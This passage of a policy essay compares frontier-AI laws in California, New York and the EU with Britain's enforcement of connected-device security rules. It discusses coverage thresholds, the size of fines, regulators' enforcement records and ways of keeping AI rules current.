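That is below even the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would keep the best models covered, but it would also cover more and more companies whose models are ordinary by then.

A revenue threshold is easier to verify and spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue could train an extremely capable model. California would still require it to publish a basic report on a frontier model and to report serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework. The EU would apply its full duties once the laboratory put the model on the market.

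Several other gaps have little to do with either number.

**Open-weight models.** None of these laws exempts a developer of the most capable models just because anyone can download them. The EU's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. However, someone else who removes the safeguards after release will usually fall below the laws' thresholds, because they may use very little computation and earn nothing. Platforms that host models are in a similar position to online marketplaces. Checking every upload would be impractical, but a platform could verify who is uploading modified versions of a short list of highly capable models.

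A Chinese company that offers a model in California can fall under the state's law, just as a Shenzhen camera maker can fall under Britain's, but collecting a fine from either is harder. The EU requires AI providers from outside the bloc to appoint an authorised representative inside it, much as the consumer group Which? recommends for products. This helps with companies that want European customers, but does little about developers that post their models' weights online and have no European business to lose.

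**Models used only inside a company.** The American definitions depend on training, so they can cover a model before it is released. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's duties depend mainly on placing a model on the market, so they protect less against accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

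A legislator could cover more of the risk by regulating the company rather than each model. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A law could therefore count all the computation a company uses for research and training in a year, including failed runs and experiments, and then cover every highly capable model the company builds. This would include a developer that trains many efficient models below the current threshold. It would still miss a small team that builds a highly capable model with little computation, so the regulator should also be able to designate a developer based on test results. The European Commission can already classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it.

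Designation gives officials discretion, so companies near the line would not know whether the rules covered them. Published criteria, advance notice and a right of appeal would reduce that uncertainty but not remove it. A fixed numerical threshold would give companies more certainty, but it may expose the public to harm from a company just below it.

### Britain's fines for insecure devices

Britain's device regulator, OPSS, can order a company to comply, stop it from selling a product, or make it recall products already sold. It can also impose a fine without going to a criminal court. The maximum is £10 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day that the breach continues after the deadline for payment. The £10 million maximum applies to any company with worldwide revenue below £250 million, so a small manufacturer could in theory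 be fined more than its annual sales.

OPSS says it publishes every such penalty, order and recall notice. Its lists for the 18 months from October 2024 to March 2026 contain 26 actions, none of them under the PSTI regime. The list for the first six months includes the prosecution of a yacht builder, which was fined £240,000 over imported timber. Later entries concern fire-rated plywood, safety glass, toys and foaming soap.

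The regulator, OPSS, says it assessed more than 100 products and checked over 200 manufacturers' vulnerability disclosure policies in the year to March 2026. It bought products to test, including smart locks, thermostats and technology for children. It also advised businesses on the rules and helped companies correct the breaches it found. It described the year's work as partly "building evidence for future enforcement". Its account of the programme gives no pass rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the products failed.

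There is a reasonable case for this approach, because many manufacturers had misunderstood the rules, and a letter explaining that an update period needs an end date may fix the problem faster than a disputed fine. Under the UK government's guidance, enforcement will take account of "the maturity of the legislation". OPSS resolved more than 14,000 cases of all kinds during the year, mostly through guidance and support, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026). Another law firm, CMS, calls the approach to device security so far "proportionate and pragmatic".

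OPSS has been much firmer elsewhere. It made unannounced inspections of 28 manufacturers of heat-soaked safety glass and found that none could initially provide a compliant declaration of performance. It issued nine notices banning the supply of some products and warned 25 of the 28 companies about their future conduct. OPSS reports that companies had completed 88% of the required actions by the time it published its findings. Falling glass can kill, so a stricter response made sense. But missing paperwork was also a large part of that problem, and the inspections dealt with it across most of the industry.

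A simple calculation shows why occasional enforcement matters more than a high maximum. DCMS's central estimate put the continuing cost of the device rules at about £29,000 a year per manufacturer. A company that cares only about money would comply if the yearly chance of a £10 million fine were higher than:

£29,000 ÷ £10,000,000 = 0.29%

OPSS would rarely impose the maximum fine, because it considers harm, culpability and any early action to fix the breach. If the likely fine were £100,000, the chance of being fined would have to be 29% to deter a breach. After 18 months without a published penalty, few manufacturers can believe the chance is close to that. Most companies have other reasons to comply, including contracts with retailers and a preference for obeying the law. Only enforcement can influence the sellers least affected by those reasons.

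A law can allow a period of advice and limit how long it lasts. The regulator could offer help for the first year and then publish, every six months, how many products it checked, how many failed and how many still failed on a second check. It could do this without fining anyone. If the number failing a second check stayed high and the regulator still imposed no penalties, legislators could ask it why.

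### Fines on AI developers

New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation. For any developer that meets the $500 million revenue threshold, a single $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The fine would barely affect the largest developers. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly around $13 billion, and it has almost certainly grown since. A company with that revenue earns about $1.5 million an hour and could pay the fine with 40 minutes of revenue. The table applies four laws to the same company.

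| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with $13 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $1 million (0.008% of revenue) |
| California, each violation | $1 million | $1 million (0.008%) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $390 million |
| Britain's device law | 4% of worldwide revenue or £10 million, whichever is greater | $520 million |

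Britain could fine a large company 520 times as much over a smart speaker's password as New York could for a first failure to follow a frontier safety framework. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because several violations can add up and a state can also sue under other laws. Even so, the maximum American fines are too low to change an expensive decision. If delaying a model to add safeguards cost the company 1% of one month's revenue, it would lose about $11 million, eleven times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

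The maximum fine should be a percentage of revenue or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, so that it deters both established companies and those with little revenue. Daily penalties should also be based on a percentage of revenue. At Britain's rate of £20,000 a day, a company that defied the rules for a full year would pay £7.3 million, which is serious for a lock manufacturer but trivial for a frontier AI developer.

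Regulators' orders may matter more than their fines. The AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, much as OPSS can stop the sale of a device. That power is effective while the developer controls the model, but it cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is one reason to check open-weight models especially carefully before release.

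There has been little enforcement to learn from so far. California's suit against OpenAI does not rely on SB 53, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. The Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of a fine would not yet show that the Commission is reluctant to use this power, though it would be harder to excuse by late 2027.

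AI regulators have one advantage over OPSS because they can examine every covered developer each year instead of sampling a market with thousands of products. Companies could therefore expect any obvious breach to be found, so fines well below the maximum could still deter them. But a regulator that depends on five companies for information and early access may be reluctant to upset any of them. Publishing its reasons whenever it decides not to penalise a confirmed breach would make that reluctance easier to see.

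### Britain's promise to add requirements

British ministers promised almost seven years ago to add further requirements, but they have not added any. They amended the Regulations twice in 2025, but the version published by the UK Government shows that the only change to the text of the three requirements was to insert the missing word "period" in the rule on updates.

The UK Government says the first amendment, in February 2025, used powers to set requirements and to exempt products. The second came into force on 4 December 2025 and accepted the Japanese and Singaporean labels. During the debate on the second, one peer asked what would happen if the foreign schemes diverged from Britain's rules. The minister replied that the amendment accepted only specific versions of the two schemes and that Britain could withdraw from both arrangements (Westminster Brief's *Product Security and Telecommunications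 Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) (Amendment)* (2025)).

Citing a fixed version of a standard protects Parliament's control, since a foreign agency cannot change British law by editing its own document. But it also lets the law fall behind the standard. The Regulations still cite the June 2020 version of EN 303 645, although ETSI published a newer one in 2024, so a manufacturer that follows the latest version has to check whether it also meets the old one.

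The government must publish its first formal review by April 2029, five years after the Regulations took effect. It began an interim review before then, and in the summer of 2026 officials asked manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers for their views. The IoT Security Foundation arranged an online meeting for its members. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) dates the meeting to 14 August and lists its subjects: how the government and OPSS had dealt with companies, the cost and difficulty of compliance, the effects on businesses and consumers, and how Britain should respond to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

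The review's questions are sensible, but most of the people answering them are those who pay for the rules. Manufacturers can say exactly what a new label cost, but they are less likely to know whether a botnet would have hijacked their camera without it. Officials should give security researchers and the companies that botnets attack as much weight as manufacturers. Otherwise, the review may find much more evidence for easing the rules than for adding to them.

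The EU law may lead Britain to expand its own requirements anyway. From December 2027, a manufacturer that sells the same camera in France and Britain will have to meet the EU's much longer list of requirements. Extending similar duties to Britain would then cost that manufacturer little, while leaving them out could make Britain a convenient place to sell products that fail the EU's requirements. In November 2025 the minister said only that the government was considering how best to align with the EU's regime.

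Britain is again starting with a voluntary code, this time for devices used by businesses, such as office equipment that the consumer law does not cover. The government announced the decision in April 2026, according to techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026). For now it is asking manufacturers to follow principles on the NCSC's website. It will also study a certification scheme and assess possible regulation, after respondents to its call for views said it should do more to encourage adoption.

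The consumer code had attracted pledges from very few manufacturers, so a second voluntary code needs a better justification than the first. One is that businesses employ people who can read a security specification and refuse to buy a product that fails it. But attackers have hijacked business firewalls too, and the owners of the websites they attack with them have no say in what an office buys. The government could have announced with the code that it would begin drafting regulations if, for instance, fewer than half of the leading manufacturers met the most important principles two years after publication.

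The EU wrote the stages of its Cyber Resilience Act into the law itself. The reporting duties came first, and the rest will follow in December 2027. Companies can plan for each date, and a minister who wants to abandon a stage has to change the law openly. Dates can still slip, as they did when the Commission delayed its earlier radio-equipment rules by a year, to August 2025, partly because the standards were not ready. Setting a date is still better than promising to act at some point, because somebody has to explain any delay.

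### Keeping AI rules up to date

Britain's five-year review would be far too slow for AI. An AI law passed in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, would not be due for its first review until December 2026. An annual review is more suitable, but only if somebody can act on the result. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but the legislature has to pass another law to change the 10²⁶ threshold.

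The EU gives officials more power. The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or member states' governments can block. This is quicker than amending the Act itself, and it suits numbers and deadlines, which can be updated without reopening the argument over whether to have a law.

A regulator with the power to update rules can weaken them as easily as strengthen them, so an AI law could make weakening them harder. The regulator might be allowed to tighten a technical rule immediately for up to a year, after which the change would lapse unless the legislature approved it. Weakening a rule would need the legislature's approval first. Companies would reasonably object that they could face new costs at short notice, so the temporary power should cover only a short list of subjects, such as security during tests and the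 definition of a reportable incident.

An expiry clause forces legislators to decide by a fixed date whether a rule still works. It also helps anyone who can block a renewal vote. A developer that dislikes a reporting duty does not have to persuade a majority to repeal it, because the duty will lapse if legislators deadlock. Expiry clauses are therefore a poor choice for incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which will probably remain useful however models change by 2030. They are a better choice for a required monitoring method or an unusual power, such as the power to halt a model.

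Outside standards can supply technical detail that legislators lack. A law that cites one specific version will become outdated, as Britain's reference to the 2020 device standard did. If the law automatically adopts every new version, the standards body, which may include developers' staff, can change legal duties without a vote. The regulator could instead have 90 days to accept, reject or restrict each new version and publish its reasons. The European Commission, for example, restricted the radio-equipment standard.

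None of these tools would have fixed the computing threshold unless somebody had also been collecting the right information. A law that relies on a numerical threshold should require every covered developer to report the relevant figure confidentially for each major model, along with results from a common set of capability tests. The regulator could then check each year whether the most capable models were still above the threshold, and adjust or replace it before most of them fell below it.
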